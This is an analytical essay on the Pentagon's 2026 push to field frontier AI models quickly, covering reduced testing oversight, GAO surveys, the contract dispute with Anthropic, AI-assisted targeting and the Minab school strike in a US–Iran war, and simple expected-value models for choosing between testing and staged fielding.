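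The strategy also calls for the newest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. Testers could learn a fair amount in 30 days about something that happens often. An air base with 40 friendly landings a day would have 1,200 in that time, and if an aid labelled every one correctly, its failure rate would probably be below about 0.25%. But the 30 days also have to cover contracts, security checks and installation, and testers have to start counting again with each new version. If five suppliers each released a model every three months, testers would receive a new one about every 18 days.

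Projects will be judged on how quickly they deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two. The effect on missions could include mistakes if someone counts them. Use is a poorer measure, because a defender who accepts every label from the air-base aid uses it more than one who stops to check. An office whose budget depends on use therefore has little reason to encourage checking.

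Seven projects were to show what the strategy could achieve, with first demonstrations due by July. They include Agent Network and GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million staff access to AI models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. Kane and Chaudhry think it was right to remove barriers, but they complain that the department has not built up the staff, training and testing it needs to use AI widely.

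President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies both to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is hard to meet because testers can try only a few of the conditions a designer did not plan for.

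Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The first objection is only partly fair, because the memorandum gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. But checking that hundreds of projects follow those methods is harder than writing them, and a proposed AI test range depends on money from Congress.

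Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September because the purchasing system was not keeping pace with technology. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In November, Hegseth also reissued guidance meant to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The crews of those weapons, like the defenders at the air base, have to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones in seconds.

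### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy changed what the department means by "Responsible AI". Since 2021 the phrase had referred to the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes that under the strategy the phrase means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An officer who hears that a model meets the Responsible AI standard now has to ask whether anyone tested it or whether its contract just contains no usage restrictions.

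The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This conflicts with how some companies sell their models. Anthropic, an American company, tried to enforce limits on how the military used its Claude models. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) says the government blacklisted Anthropic after the company supposedly refused to allow unrestricted use of Claude in autonomous warfare. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks.

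The department had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. On 13 October, the company asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

The June memorandum extends the government's position to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's aims to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

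The government's argument is strongest against letting companies switch systems off. Defenders who depend on an aid should not lose it during a raid because a company objects to the war. The ban on unapproved changes would also help keep test results valid.

Who should set limits on use is a harder question. Officials answer to voters and courts in a way that companies do not, which is a good reason to let officials decide how to use lawful force. But a supplier may know about weaknesses that its customer has not found, and permitting every lawful use does not establish which uses a model is good enough for. Lawfulness can also depend on reliability, because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. If suppliers no longer set limits, the department needs testers to help it work them out itself.

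### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's independent office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing had recovered to 45 by that September. Over roughly the same period, the programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173.

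The load rose from about two programmes per post to nearly four. These figures probably understate the increase, because Hegseth's order also ended contractor support. The cuts do not explain the whole fall in the number of programmes on the list, because some left it for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

The programmes meant to move fastest received the least oversight. The middle tier of acquisition lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on this route, or 14%, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work. Its staff warned that the services could use the route to avoid tests required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

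The remaining staff took on programmes outside their fields and told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception an enemy might use against the air-base aid. They also lost secure workspace and, for about two months, access to test data, according to the congressional news service Legis1. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

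GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an office that examines fewer weapons will find fewer faults.

A separate GAO survey looked at AI. It asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main answers:

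| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will anyone monitor the system's output continuously after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |

A team that looks for risks usually finds some, so it is not necessarily a bad sign that six officials had identified risks. The four who had identified none may have had safer projects, less advanced ones, or teams that had not looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a department that fields systems early has to find their faults while they are in use.

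The survey gives some idea of how prepared the department was when it decided to speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that an Air Force respondent said companies revealed too little about their models' data and workings. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show the effects of the January strategy, and its ten chosen projects can't represent all 378 that the department had counted by February 2026.

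The office meant to help with such problems had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing problem, but had not done so as of 22 October.

The reorganisation also created a conflict of interest, because one official oversees both the staff who promote safeguards and the board that can waive them. In August 2025 the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the Responsible AI office's parent organisation. The January strategy then made the same under secretary responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board.

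### Targeting at speed in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

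A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken much longer. A hundred teams working in parallel could have spent nearly two and a half hours per target, and staff may have prepared many targets before the war. To judge the quality of the checking, an outsider would need to know how many people did it, how long they took and how often they rejected a target. The published totals for targets and strikes don't include this information.

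Speed can increase the harm from mistakes even when the error rate stays the same. If 1% of targets are wrong, 1,000 targets include ten mistakes and 13,000 include 130. A force that doubles its pace would have to halve its error rate to keep the number of mistakes per day constant. But a slower campaign would hit fewer real military targets per day and might last longer, so it is not necessarily safer for civilians.

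### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said it had grounds to believe the attack was an American airstrike and a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about AI's role in the strike comes from officials who spoke to journalists, notably for a Bloomberg investigation in September.

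| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A strike on the school killed well over 100 people, most of them children | UN mission, press reports | Established |
| The United States carried it out | UN mission, unnamed US officials | Well supported, but not officially acknowledged |
| Intelligence about the site was years out of date | Unnamed US officials, commercial satellite images | Well supported |
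| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg | Alleged |
| Over-reliance on Maven contributed | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Alleged |
| A person made the final decision | The belief of a retired general, David Petraeus | Plausible, but unconfirmed |

The most detailed allegations concern old data. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, reports that the US military had classed the site of the Iranian primary school as a military facility years before the strike. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

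Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

If these reports are right, Maven could have processed an old record exactly as its designers intended and still presented a school as a target, which is different from an image-recognition error. The staff trusted it to perform a check that, according to its maker, was not one of its functions. Whether this was automation bias is less clear, because the people who approved the strike may not have had access to the analysts' warning.

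Armed forces have made targeting mistakes because of old records without using AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for another building, and US databases still listed the embassy at its former address. It is unclear whether AI made the mistake at Minab more likely, for instance by replacing hours of work in which an analyst might have looked at a recent picture. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, alleges that it did and also blames cuts to staff who worked on protecting civilians. But this is a partisan newsletter relaying Bloomberg's reporting, and its headline overstates the evidence, since the officials described AI as one of several causes.

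The strike is also poor evidence against the January strategy in particular. It happened only 50 days after Hegseth signed the memo, and Project Maven dates from 2017. Reports that Claude helped with the campaign's targeting don't show that it helped select the school.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could help because it can compare thousands of old records with recent images. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets depend on outdated records and the new check catches nine. The tenth would then be harder to find, because staff would have more reason to assume the software had dealt with the problem. Central Command would need to measure what the check misses and tell its staff.

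### The case for speed

Hegseth mainly argues that caution also leads to deaths. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase will be late, expensive or disappointing, while operational risk is the chance that forces will fail in combat. Soldiers who wait for a new system have to fight with the old one, which may be worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

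One kind of risk can turn into the other. If the department buys an aid that mislabels friendly aircraft and nobody discovers the fault before the aid reaches an air base, the purchasing risk becomes a risk to pilots.

The war in Ukraine offers stronger support for speed. Ukraine and Russia have repeatedly changed their drones' radio frequencies, software and guidance to evade each other's jamming. Both now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Test evidence loses value as an enemy adapts, so a two-year test programme might have certified a drone against jammers the enemy had already replaced. The January strategy accordingly calls for feedback "within days not years" and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

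However, this is an argument for testing more often, not less. A drone unit can usually see at once whether a modified drone got through, and a cheap drone that misses its target is a small loss. But the users of a targeting system may not learn for months that a building was a school. Some Ukrainians with experience of fast development also see the danger. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the Minab strike exposed a familiar hazard of semi-autonomous warfare.

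Haste can also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model, and then avoid using it, if nobody has worked out how it fails. The department's 2022 plan similarly presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitation.

### When is a test worth the wait?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that fielding a sound system is worth 100 points and fielding an unsound one costs 300. A perfect test would identify every unsound system, but the delay would cost 10. If *p* is the chance that the system is sound:

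value of fielding now = 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*)

value of testing first = 100*p* − 10

| Chance that the system is sound | Field now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 70 |
| 99% | 96 | 89 |

At 80% the test is well worth the delay, and at 99% it isn't. The two choices are equal when the expected cost of failure, 300(1 − *p*), is the same as the cost of delay. In general, fielding now is better if:

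*p* > 1 − (cost of delay ÷ cost of failure)

Here that is 1 − 10/300, or 96.7%. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk amounts to saying that *p* is above this threshold. It can be true of one system and false of another:

| Invented case | Cost of delay | Cost of failure | Field now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that drafts routine reports | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| The original example | 10 | 300 | 96.7% |
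| The same system with an attack under way | 60 | 300 | 80% |
| A weapon whose mistake could widen a war | 10 | 3,000 | 99.7% |

Using GenAI.mil to write routine documents is probably close to the first case, so a fast rollout makes sense. A blanket rule that speed matters more than imperfect alignment is much harder to defend when it also covers software that ranks targets.

The calculation also depends on a political judgement about how much weight to give the different people at risk. Soldiers bear much of the harm from delay, while failure may harm foreign civilians who have no say in the decision. An official who gave less weight to those civilians would count failure as less harmful and so set a lower threshold for fielding a system.

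The greater practical problem is that an untested system has no measured value of *p*. A supporter of speed who believes it is 99% and a critic who believes it is 80% could agree about how bad each outcome would be and still reach opposite conclusions. A contractor's record might help, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past projects, a contractor would need 28 successes and no failures to reach 96.7%. An official whom the department judges on speed of deployment also has a reason to prefer a higher estimate.

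Someone who can't choose between the two estimates can compare the losses from each possible mistake. Testing first wastes 7 points if the true figure is 99%, while fielding at once wastes 50 if it is 80%. A cautious official should therefore test, even without knowing the probability. If an attack is under way and the delay takes away 60 points instead of 10, the official should field at once, because testing would waste 57 points at 99% and fielding at once would waste nothing at 80%.

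### Short tests and staged fielding

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, involving testers early and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Defense Department's policies for its largest programmes and for the middle tier largely lacked these practices. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and expected to make the changes between the end of 2026 and January 2028. By then, forces could have received several generations of AI models under the 30-day target.

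Suppose a short test adds only 2 points of loss and catches four out of five unsound systems without rejecting any sound ones. Alternatively, the force could field the system in stages, with one unit in ten using it while the others wait. If the first stage reveals any fault, an unsound system does a tenth of the damage, or 30 points, and the other units' delay adds 9 points of loss.

| Chance that the system is sound | Field everywhere now | Perfect test first | Short test first | One unit in ten first |
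|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 70 | 66 | 65 |
| 90% | 60 | 80 | 82 | 78 |
| 99% | 96 | 89 | 96.4 | 89.7 |

The short test is better than immediate fielding in every row, though only barely at 99%, so the supporter and the critic could agree to run it without agreeing on *p*. Staged fielding scores slightly lower here than a perfect test at 80% and 90%, but no test is perfect, and real use can reveal problems that a test range may not, such as defenders who gradually stop checking labels.

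These results depend on the short test being good at finding faults. If it caught only one unsound system in ten, it would be worth 24 at 80%, hardly better than no test. A short test is likely to miss a system's vulnerability to an enemy's new trick.

Staged fielding requires someone to watch the first units and pass on what they learn. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the department start requiring officials to systematically collect lessons from the AI they buy, and the department agreed.

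A force that attacks about 1,000 targets on the first day of a war has no time to begin with small trials, so it must run them in peacetime. Staff could practise on a list of real sites whose present use is known, including some former bases that are now schools or clinics. Examiners could count how many outdated records the software and its users catch together, and how many the users approve because they assume the software has checked them.

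Finally, someone has to be willing to withdraw a faulty system. Under the January strategy, an officer who withdraws one also lowers the usage figures that help decide its funding. The decision would be safer with someone whose budget does not depend on those figures.
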